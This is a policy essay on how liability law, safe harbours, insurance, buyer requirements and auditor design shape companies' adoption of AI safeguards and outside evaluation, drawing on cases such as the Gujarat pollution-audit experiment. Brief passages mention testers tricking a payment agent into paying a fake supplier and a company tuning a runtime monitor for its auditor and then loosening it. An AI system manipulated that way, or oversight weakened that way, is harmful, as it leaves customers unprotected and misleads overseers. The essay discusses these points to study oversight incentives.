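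The safe harbour is a defence only to tort claims, which are claims for wrongful harm, so a customer can still sue for breach of contract. It also does not prevent a lawsuit, and after a breach the company has to argue in court that its programme was good enough. ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018) contrasts this approach with California's, which gave people a right to sue businesses that failed to maintain reasonable security.

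No widely cited figure shows how many Ohio companies adopted a framework because of the law. Companies do not have to register or obtain a certificate to qualify, so there is no ready-made list of them. A good study would compare companies in Ohio with similar ones elsewhere, before and after 2018. *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) discusses Ohio's law, but its survey was of organisations in Indiana.

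Legislators have copied the idea anyway. Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025) lists Connecticut, Iowa, Oregon, Tennessee and Utah alongside Ohio. This shows that the laws are popular with legislatures, but not whether companies responded. In Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*, Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security calls Ohio's approach "a promising model". His organisation publishes one of the frameworks these laws recognise, so it gains when more companies follow them.

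Supporters argue that a safe harbour gives companies a reason to take precautions they would otherwise skip. Critics reply that companies will choose the cheapest check that qualifies for the protection. Both can be right, as the earlier example shows. The strong check is the monitor that costs 300,000 and cuts customers' losses from 1 million to 400,000. A weak check costs 50,000 and cuts them only to 900,000. The table shows the company's total cost in thousands, including the check and any payments to customers.

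| What the company must pay for | No check | Weak check | Strong check | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the losses | 1,000 | 950 | 700 | Strong check |
| A fifth of the losses | 200 | 230 | 380 | No check |
| All of the losses, or none if it has either check | 1,000 | 50 | 300 | Weak check |
| A fifth of the losses, or none if it has either check | 200 | 50 | 300 | Weak check |

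Where companies already pay for all the harm they do, this safe harbour leads the company to replace the strong check with the weak one. Losses rise from 400,000 to 900,000, and customers bear them. Where victims recover only a fifth of their losses, the safe harbour leads a company that had no check to install one. Losses then fall by 100,000, but customers also give up 200,000 in compensation.

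A law could limit liability only for companies that use the strong check. A company that pays for all the harm it causes would then keep the check, but one that pays for a fifth of the harm would still do nothing, because the check costs more than the protection is worth. A demanding safe harbour therefore works only if companies outside it face fairly strong liability.

### When a company's own tests become evidence

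Learning about a fault creates a legal risk, the *K* in the earlier formula, because a customer who sues can usually demand the company's test reports. Suppose testers trick a payment agent into paying a fake supplier in 3 of 100 attempts, and the company launches the agent anyway. A customer who later loses money can use the report to argue that the company knew about the fault.

Companies try to keep such reports confidential by having lawyers commission them, but this does not always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report by the security firm Mandiant on the bank's 2019 data breach. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The results of a routine test before a launch would probably be even harder to keep confidential, since the test's purpose is plainly commercial.

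Under American evidence rules, a plaintiff generally cannot use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it was negligent, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. That rule does not cover tests done before the accident. A 2026 Connecticut law goes further for software that helps employers make decisions about staff. According to DCI Consulting's *Connecticut's New AI Law*, courts may treat an employer's testing for bias as a mitigating factor in a discrimination case, and may consider how good and how recent the tests were and what they found. Careful testing can therefore help an employer's case, but a bad result that the employer ignored probably would not.

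It is unclear whether such protections lead to more testing. Potoski and Prakash found that factories were no more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification in American states that protected firms which disclosed and corrected environmental violations.

### AI insurance and AI lawsuits

Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Because the Verisk wording is optional, its existence does not show how many policies contain it.

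An exclusion puts the risk back on the company, which should make a monitor more attractive, though less so to a small company that could not pay a large claim anyway. Exclusions could also create demand for separate AI policies, as they did for cyber insurance. According to Woods and Moore, older policies often did not mention cyberattacks, and insurers removed the ambiguity by excluding them and selling cyber cover separately. Insurers that sell AI cover separately could ask for an outside test first, and one such policy already accompanies the AIUC-1 certificate.

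*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes making liability insurance compulsory for AI developers. Insurers, unlike certifiers who earn a fee, would then risk their own money on their judgement of a developer's safety. But cyber insurers also had their own money at stake, and for two decades they competed by asking fewer questions, until heavy ransomware losses changed that. If the worst AI accidents are rare, insurers may have no comparable run of losses to learn from until one happens.

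Several state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in 2026, testing how far existing law reaches. The cases are too recent to show whether they will make developers use more outside checks. A state's suit differs from an injured customer's because the state can seek penalties or changes to a product as well as compensation. Connecticut also treats the two differently, letting AI companies use certificates to defend against suits by injured customers but not suits by the state.

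Connecticut's legislators first considered a stronger reward, a "safe harbor program", but the state Senate removed it from an earlier bill and added a pilot of independent verification, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The version now in force, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations from October 2027 to March 2031. These are private bodies that check AI models against a standard, and AI companies can choose whether to take part.

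A verified company that faces a private suit over injury or property damage may show the court its verification if the harm is one the verifier checked for. The act does not make this evidence decisive, so the company can still lose. The company may not use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a repair the verifier required.

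These limits address part of the critics' case. A company that buys a certificate that is easy to get must still persuade a court that it took reasonable care, so it keeps most of its incentive to prevent harm. They also make the reward small. American courts often already let a company show that it followed industry standards, so the act may add little to what a company with good records could already argue. The pilot's rules also do not shield a verifier's findings from plaintiffs, which may deter a company that expects unfavorable findings.

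The pilot could still reward weak checks, because the act lets each organisation applying to be a verifier propose its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom, the organisation behind the model legislation for this approach, describes verifiers differently, as checking whether products meet safety standards set by the state. If five verifiers compete for the same clients, the most lenient may win most of them, as happened with cyber insurers. The department can suspend a verifier whose methods prove ineffective, including after a verified model causes the harm the verifier was supposed to check for.

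Unlike Ohio's law, the pilot includes an official evaluation, which may consider how much of the industry took part. The department must complete it by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after the pilot begins. By then the state should know how many companies sought verification, but it will probably have seen too few serious accidents to tell whether their models were safer.

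## What happened when large buyers required safeguards

A large customer can refuse to buy a product that lacks a safeguard, without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. This raises *R* in the earlier formula, the profit on sales that a firm would not make without the tool. Other customers get the safeguard too if the supplier sells everyone the same product, but the rest of the market may not change if the supplier builds a separate version for the large customer, as cloud companies often do for governments.

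A buyer's rule can also affect firms that don't sell to that buyer. In the earlier example of ten firms and a shared certificate, if a buyer required seven of them to have the certificate, it would become worth having for the other three. The best test of whether this happens in practice comes from the construction industry.

### Green buildings in California

By 2008, 40 Californian cities had adopted a green building policy. Most of these policies required new city-owned buildings to meet LEED, a certification scheme run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. LEED awards points for measures ranging from installing bicycle racks to cleaning up a polluted site. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines whether private developers in these cities also adopted LEED, even though the rules did not apply to them.

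Cities that adopt green policies tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the policies' effect. Simcoe and Toffel left out seven cities that also imposed green rules on private builders, and the state's four largest cities, which had no good match. They compared the rest with cities of similar population where Toyota Priuses made up a similar share of registered cars, a rough sign of residents' concern for the environment. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. The two groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations.

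Each year that a city had a policy was associated with about 2.1 extra private buildings registered for LEED, roughly 30% of the average city's total of 7.4 for the whole period. The policies led to only about 0.56 extra public buildings a year, so the private increase was nearly four times the increase in the government's own buildings. Registration only declares an intention to certify, but few registered buildings seem to fail to get certified. The number of local architects, contractors and other professionals who had passed the LEED exam also grew by an extra 9.2 a year, or 22%, though that estimate is less certain.

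The effect seems to have spread to neighbouring cities. Simcoe and Toffel matched 80 cities that had no policy, but bordered a city that did, with 291 others. The bordering cities had 12% more private registrations and 10% more specialists for each year the neighbouring city's policy was in place. This counts against easier permits for green projects as the explanation, since officials in the cities with policies had no say over permits elsewhere.

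Simcoe and Toffel did not find that the policies had more effect where residents already favoured green products, as they should have if they worked by making people aware of LEED. The effect was also, if anything, slightly stronger in large cities, whereas it should have been strongest in small cities with little competition if the policies had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper.

Simcoe and Toffel favour a third explanation, that developers were waiting for trained specialists and specialists were waiting for work, until the cities provided that work. To test this, they needed differences in the supply of specialists that local developers had not caused, so they used policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Those policies should affect local developers mainly by increasing the number of trained architects who also work in their area. More specialists led to more private registrations.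 In a separate test based on the amount of new construction, each private registration led to about three more specialists. Both effects must exist for developers and specialists to be stuck waiting for each other, but they don't prove that this happened.

The weakest part of the study is its comparison of the same cities before and after they adopted a policy. The estimates for those 26 cities are in the expected direction but are not statistically significant. The estimates for neighbouring cities are significant, but the number of specialists there was already growing unusually fast before the policy began. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about the coming policy could explain this early growth, but wider regional enthusiasm for green building could also explain it.

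Developers also had their own reasons to want LEED certification. It cost $2,000 in fees and about $30,000 in extra design and paperwork for a typical project, but other studies found that certified buildings rented for 3–5% more. Government is an unusually large customer in construction, and LEED was already becoming the leading standard. Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the extra certificates saved any energy.

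A government that bought only independently tested AI agents would give AI evaluators and auditors steady work. Private companies could then hire the people these testers had trained, as they could with LEED specialists. But companies would have less reason to hire them than landlords had to seek LEED certification, unless the companies' own customers paid more for a tested agent.

### The payment card standard

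Card companies can impose PCI DSS on shops because they control a service that nearly every shop needs, even though they buy nothing from the shops. They founded the PCI Security Standards Council to write the standard but kept enforcement for themselves. The council's chief technology officer confirms in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* that the council plays no part in enforcing compliance. A card company holds the shop's bank responsible, and the bank usually passes any fine on to the shop. The largest shops need a yearly audit, while many smaller ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

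Deadlines appear to have made a large difference. In December 2006, Visa announced that it would fine the banks of large American merchants that had not shown compliance by set dates in 2007, and reward banks whose merchants complied early. Visa later reported that about three-quarters of the largest merchants had shown compliance by the end of 2007, up from a small minority at the start of 2006. Merchants were under pressure from more than the fines, since TJ Maxx's parent company disclosed a very large breach in January 2007 that frightened other retailers.

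Far fewer companies kept every control in place between audits. Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments, has tracked this since 2008, according to its *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights*. It measures this through interim assessments, which companies undergo between their yearly ones. In 2012, 7.5% of companies passed, and in 2013, 11.1% did, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). The share was about 20% in Verizon's 2015 report, as Digital Transactions reported. It reached 55.4% in 2016, as Information Security Buzz reported, but had fallen to 27.9% by 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

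These figures make security look worse than it was, because a company fails if it misses a single requirement. Network Computing's *Most Organizations Fall Short On PCI DSS, Verizon Reports* (2011) reports that only about one in five of Verizon's clients was fully compliant at the first assessment, but the others still passed about 80% of the tests on average. The sample is also not random because assessors choose whether to contribute their reports, so some of the rise and fall in the figures may come from changes in who contributed.

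Still, what the card companies enforced would help explain why shops complied better at the yearly audit than during the rest of the year. A shop that let a control lapse in March and restored it before its December audit would generally pay no fine, unless thieves broke in between. If a buyer asks an AI supplier for a yearly certificate, the supplier could likewise configure a monitor carefully for the auditor and loosen it afterwards.

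Verizon also found that none of the companies whose card breaches it investigated was fully compliant at the time. This supports the standard less than it seems to, because nearly half of the companies Verizon assessed in 2016 were not fully compliant either, and an investigator who knows that thieves got in will look hard for a gap.

### Defence contractors who graded themselves

Since 2017, the US Department of Defense has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow a federal security standard. The standard, NIST SP 800-171, has 110 requirements, such as limiting who can log in and planning for incidents. For years the department mostly relied on contractors to assess their own compliance and enter their scores, on a scale from −203 to 110, in a government database. The department's contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) assigns these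 scores a confidence level of "Low".

Outside checks gave good reason to doubt that contractors were following the security requirements. In 2019, the DoD Office of Inspector General audited security at nine contractors and found that contractors did not apply the requirements consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The 2019 sample was not statistical and both samples were tiny, so they can't show how common the problem was among roughly 200,000 defence companies.

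MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, had the starkest known gap between a self-reported score and an outside assessment. It gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. Skadden's *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (2025) adds that only about 22% of the required controls were in place.

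MORSECORP admitted these facts in the settlement but told SecurityWeek that it had not committed fraud and that an outside party had since confirmed a perfect score of 110. The case also shows that learning about a fault can create legal risk, because the consultant's finding became evidence against the company that had paid for it. A company that had corrected its score promptly would have been in a much stronger position. The whistleblower who brought the lawsuit received $851,000, so a false score can be risky even when the buyer never checks it.

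The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, in 2020 to replace self-grading, and simplified it in 2024. Companies with the least sensitive information would still assess themselves. Many with more sensitive information would need an assessment by an accredited outside assessor every three years, and government assessors would examine those in the most critical programmes. The first phase began in November 2025 and accepted self-assessments. Outside assessments were to become widespread from 10 November 2026.

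Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports on a survey of 302 contractors in May 2026, as that date approached. Their average self-assessed score had risen to 51, from 33 a year earlier, but the share who were very or extremely confident in their score had dropped from 89% to 65%. The prospect of an outside check may have made contractors look at their own systems more critically. The survey was done for CyberSheath, which sells help with CMMC and benefits when contractors feel unready.

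In a study reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had already gone through an outside assessment said they had passed on the first attempt. These contractors were probably better prepared than most, since they were assessed early and 97% had hired outside help.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase, four months before it was due to begin. It also told contracting officers to remove outside-assessment requirements from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Officials said the programme was too expensive for small businesses. The department had estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on a first outside assessment, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest covering the company's own preparation and time. The Small Business Administration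 put the total, including security improvements, at up to $594,000.

Much of the larger figure is the cost of meeting requirements that had been in these companies' contracts for years. CSIS points out that some critics confused the price of the assessment with the price of the security itself. A contractor that had done everything it claimed would mostly pay the smaller cost of the assessment, while one that had not would also have to pay for the security it had skipped when it graded itself.

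Small companies nevertheless had some fair complaints. Large contractors were demanding the stricter certification even from subcontractors that did not handle sensitive information, in case they had to handle it later. A buyer's rule can spread this way beyond the suppliers it was meant for, and here it raised costs for companies with little to protect. A newcomer might also have to pay for a new network and an assessment before bidding for its first contract, which established suppliers had already paid for. Assessors were also scarce. By late 2025 there were only 92 approved organisations and 633 certified assessors, and GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage.

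The department's retreat shows a limit to a buyer's power. If too few suppliers can pass, the buyer has to delay purchases or issue waivers. The department was also trying to attract new suppliers and buy faster. Card companies risked less by being strict, because a fined shop would almost certainly keep taking cards.

More than half of those who answered the department's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined several steps to fix the programme. *CMMC Pause*, by the security consultancy Hive Systems, says these included clearer labelling of sensitive information, credit for work done under other standards and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. By the end of October,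 the department had approved none of them. Contractors still had to follow the security standard and assess their own compliance, subject to government spot checks.

### Cloud services and AI

FedRAMP is the programme that approves cloud services for American federal agencies. Approval has often taken a year or more and cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. Traditionally, a company also had to find an agency willing to sponsor it, so a newcomer needed a government customer before it could be approved. But other agencies can then reuse the approval instead of starting again. In 2025 the programme began testing a faster route that relies more on automated checks and less on paperwork.

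FedRAMP also reaches companies that don't sell to the government directly. MORSECORP admitted that it had used an outside email host without making sure the host met security requirements equivalent to a FedRAMP standard. A company that provides an AI monitor from its own cloud could face the same demand once one of its customers takes on defence work.

Federal rules for buying AI have so far required less outside checking than CMMC would have. In its April 2025 memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how agencies buy and manage technology, told agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and that make it easier to change supplier. A companion memo required agencies to test AI before using it for "high-impact" purposes,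 such as decisions that affect people's rights or safety, and to monitor it afterwards. Agencies can do this testing themselves or rely partly on what the supplier provides.

In December 2025 the office added rules for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Agencies could buy only models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and had to obtain documents such as the supplier's acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. A supplier can write these documents without letting an outsider examine anything, so the rules could make documentation a habit across the industry while doing little for outside evaluators.

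Large companies often ask AI suppliers for the same security evidence they ask other software sellers for, such as a SOC 2 report, along with promises about how the supplier will use their data. Some now ask for more. Microsoft added AI requirements to its supplier programme in 2024, and it asks some suppliers of AI systems for a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI. Like the older ISO standards, ISO/IEC 42001 does not require any particular result. A small supplier might get the certificate for one customer and then show it to all its other customers, so a private buyer's rule could spread through a market.

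Government purchases probably influence AI developers less than they influence construction companies, because AI developers have so many other customers. The accounting company from the opening example could ignore federal rules if it sold only to private businesses, but it would find a requirement shared by several large banks much harder to ignore.

### When the buyer objects to the limits

A large buyer can also use its power to oppose a safeguard. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier's products. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according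 to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's decision still stood in mid-November.

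The limits in this dispute were a developer's own conditions of sale, so the case does not show that the Pentagon objects to outside testing or monitoring. But other developers can see from it that insisting on a limit can have consequences beyond losing one contract. A developer that relies heavily on government work might not ask for such limits, while one with mostly private customers might keep them, especially if those customers trust it more because of them.

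The majority's reasoning could also matter to sellers of runtime monitors. If a monitor runs in its seller's cloud, the seller can change what it blocks after the sale, much as Anthropic could influence its models. A military buyer worried about this would have reason to accept only monitors that it hosts and controls itself. The safeguard would remain in place, but nobody outside the organisation could see whether it was switched on.

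## What randomised experiments show about auditors, disclosure and labels

Studies of California's green building policies and ISO 14001 had to correct for the fact that cities and factories chose to take part. These corrections can miss differences that nobody recorded, such as how conscientious their managers are. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding at random who joins. If a lottery puts 200 of 400 factories under a new rule, both groups should have about the same number of conscientious managers, so a large difference that appears later is probably due to the rule.

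### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to undergo a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report and barred audit firms from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

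*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

During 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and left a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate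 half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated measurements at some of these plants too. For particles in chimney gas, the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in about 29% of their readings.

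The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm passed fewer readings at plants assigned to it at random than at plants that had hired it. So the improvement did not come from the new system attracting firms that were already more honest.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the comparison plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. On one common measure, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Where plants' waste water got no further treatment, the average was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution considerably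 and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty comparison plants also account for part of the gap. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Honest reports led mainly the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish those plants severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

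Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements. With checks alone, auditors would still depend on plants for work and benefit from a reputation for leniency. Even with random assignment, the old price would not have covered the laboratory tests.

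The bonus also avoids the problem Bova found with paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch. Auditors in Gujarat earned it when their reports matched a second measurement, so an honest auditor could collect it even if every plant was clean.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though their figure for the cost of cutting pollution is incomplete. They also warn that the engineers might have started colluding with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

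### Who should choose an AI company's evaluator

Several proposals would have a government license private verifiers and let AI developers choose and pay their own. One is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argues in his AI Frontiers essay that developers will look for the most lenient verifier. Like Zeltser, he compares this to the way issuers of securities shopped around for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

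Supporters answer that the government can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Weil replies that a government expert enough to judge the verifiers would need them much less. Evidence from Gujarat supports his worry, because the regulator there could strike off dishonest auditors and false reports were still common. But it also suggests a simpler form of supervision than he allows for. Engineers could repeat a sample of the measurements, so the regulator did not have to review every auditor's judgement.

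Weil prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would do the verifying themselves or hire evaluators. A common objection is that Underwriters Laboratories is still widely trusted even though manufacturers pay it to test their products. He answers that people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so manufacturers gain from a strict test, whereas frontier AI can harm people who never bought it. By that reasoning, it is less worrying for the accounting company to choose the auditor of its payment agent, because its customers bear much of the risk. Weil also concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe too large for it to cover. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

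The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system much closer to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and pooled fees from companies that opt in would fund the system. Gujarat also assigned auditors and paid them from a pool, but its plants were legally required to undergo an audit, whereas a developer that expected a bad result could decline to opt in. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which supports relying on private auditors but also raises concerns about who would run the clearinghouse.

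The shortage of experts is a serious practical difficulty for any lottery that assigns auditors. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a draw from a general list might send a specialist in payment fraud. The clearinghouse could draw only from auditors qualified for the task, but if only two qualify, the developer will soon know both very well. Weil responds that insurers can hire the same specialists that verifiers would.

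Access may be harder to solve. A pollution auditor needs about a day at the plant, while an AI evaluator may need a version of the model with reduced safety training and confidential details of how the developer built it. A developer might share these with an evaluator it trusts but give an assigned one only what the law requires. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they take a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would also mean repeating security checks and access setup less often, but they would give the evaluator and developer more time to grow friendly.

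For frontier developers, AI Frontiers has the stronger argument about cost, because companies that raise tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford an evaluation or an insurance premium, though the same fee could stop a sixty-person company from launching its product.

Accreditation is a more conventional remedy. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, argues against simply transferring a proposal for strict auditor liability from financial markets to AI. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes an alternative in which outside examiners would follow rules on competence and independence like those for the European Union's notified bodies, private organisations that check products such as medical devices. AI companies would also have something like an audit committee to deal with the examiner. But European manufacturers generally choose and pay their notified body, so this model relies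 on accreditation to control a conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

An independent auditor can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but apparently covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

### Publishing bad results

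An outsider can also put pressure on a company by publishing how it performs. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 7,919 American organisations. The study measured the spam leaving each organisation's network, which is often sent by computers that criminals have infected. This spam mostly bothers other people, so an organisation has little reason of its own to stop it.

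Brooks's *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* describes an experiment that sorted organisations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. In each group, one organisation received nothing, one received a private report with its spam volume, its rank among its peers and some of the internet addresses responsible, and one received a similar report and was told that anyone could look up its results on a public website. Over the next six months, the private reports had no effect. Among organisations with public results, the 25% that sent the most spam cut it by about a third, while those that sent less did not cut theirs.

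This design separates the effect of information from the effect of publicity, which a single treatment combining the two could not have done. Organisations that knew about the problem and had a list of addresses to fix did nothing until outsiders could also see it. The effect appeared only among the worst offenders, which makes it less certain than an effect across the whole sample, though it makes sense that they had the most to be embarrassed about. Spam is also only a rough sign of weak security, and a company can clean up a few infected machines without improving anything else.

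*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, a later experiment by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, covered 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions. Half of the firms got up to three emails in 2017 about their security ranking, which also appeared on a public website. Spam from these firms fell significantly compared with the other half. The number of fraudulent websites on their servers did not fall overall, and there was only weak evidence of a decline among firms that did not sell internet access or web hosting. Because every treated firm got both the emails and the publicity, the experiment cannot confirm that private warnings are useless.

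A public ranking of AI vendors would depend largely on what the vendors chose to reveal, because researchers cannot count an AI agent's wrong payments independently, as they can with spam. In theory, this should not matter much, because buyers would assume the worst about a vendor that revealed nothing.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that theory with a simple laboratory game. One player, the sender, had information that another player, the receiver, needed. The sender could reveal it or keep quiet. Senders mostly revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted these reactions accurately, and how much they withheld depended on their predictions.

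In the earlier example of ten vendors with safety scores from 1 to 10, suppose buyers assume that any vendor that doesn't publish its score is a 4. Vendors with a 1, 2 or 3 then gain by staying silent. Their scores average 2, so buyers overrate them by an average of two points. Feedback might correct this, but only slowly where failures are rare. A marketplace could help by writing "no test result published" beside a vendor's name instead of leaving a blank.

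### Labels and what people would pay for them

Shoppers in experiments respond to security labels. In 2021 the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government ran an online experiment in which participants chose between smart devices and were randomly assigned to see one of three kinds of label. All three made people more likely to choose a device that carried one, and a shield with four grades had the largest effect. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* describes a similar experiment, in which people preferred labelled devices except when the label implied weak security. Few manufacturers would print a label implying weak security under a voluntary scheme.

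People in such exercises usually spend no money of their own, so they can choose the safer camera without paying more for it. Emami-Naeini and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, a study that gave 180 people a reason to choose as they really would. In one example from Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), a participant could take $15 off a smart speaker that received automatic security updates or $35 off one that did not, so choosing the safer speaker meant giving up $20. Participants would pay up to 50% more for devices with reassuring labels than for devices with none.

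That result may not hold for actual purchases. The 50% is the top of the range, and a study about labels draws more attention to them than a shop does, where shoppers also consider the brand, the reviews and whatever is on sale. A better test would have an online shop show the label to a random half of its visitors and compare what each group bought and later returned.

A label on an AI agent could quickly go out of date, because the vendor can replace the model inside the agent. The label might also make staff check the agent's work less carefully, and researchers who measured only trust or sales would count that as a success. Businesses buy many of these agents through purchasing departments, so studies of people choosing speakers at home are weak evidence of demand.

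### What researchers could randomise for AI

Enough companies deploy AI to make a randomised trial possible. Apollo Research already gives away a basic version of its monitor, so a lottery for free access to it would reveal little. A sponsor could instead pay for installation, or for a version that companies host themselves, and offer this to a random half of applicants. Six months later, researchers could check how many companies still had the monitor running and how severe an action had to be before it was blocked. Varying the discount at random would show how much of companies' reluctance is due to price.

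Measuring whether the monitor prevents accidents would be much harder. Suppose 400 companies take part, 2% would normally have a serious accident in a year, and the monitor halves that risk. Researchers would expect four accidents among the 200 companies without the monitor and two among the 200 with it, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. They could learn more by planting harmless test failures, such as a fake supplier invoice, and recording whether the monitor caught them and whether anyone acted on the alert.

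A lottery among frontier developers would have too few participants. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose three for assigned evaluators, so even the clearest result, with those three all safer than the other three, would occur by chance one time in 20. Researchers could instead randomise within each company, using a draw for each model to decide which tests go to an evaluator the developer picked and which go to an assigned one. This would show whether the same evaluators report differently depending on who hired them, as the auditors in Gujarat did. It could not show whether the developer became safer overall, because the same safety team would see all the results.

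Repeat checks would also be less reliable for AI than in Gujarat, where two engineers who sample the same waste pipe within a fortnight should get similar readings. Good AI evaluators may find different weaknesses because they tried different attacks, and the developer may have updated the model between checks. A bonus for agreement could push evaluators towards standard tests and away from unusual attacks that find something new. It would be fairer to have a second team try to reproduce a reported result from the first team's logs, although that would not catch a failure the first team never looked for.

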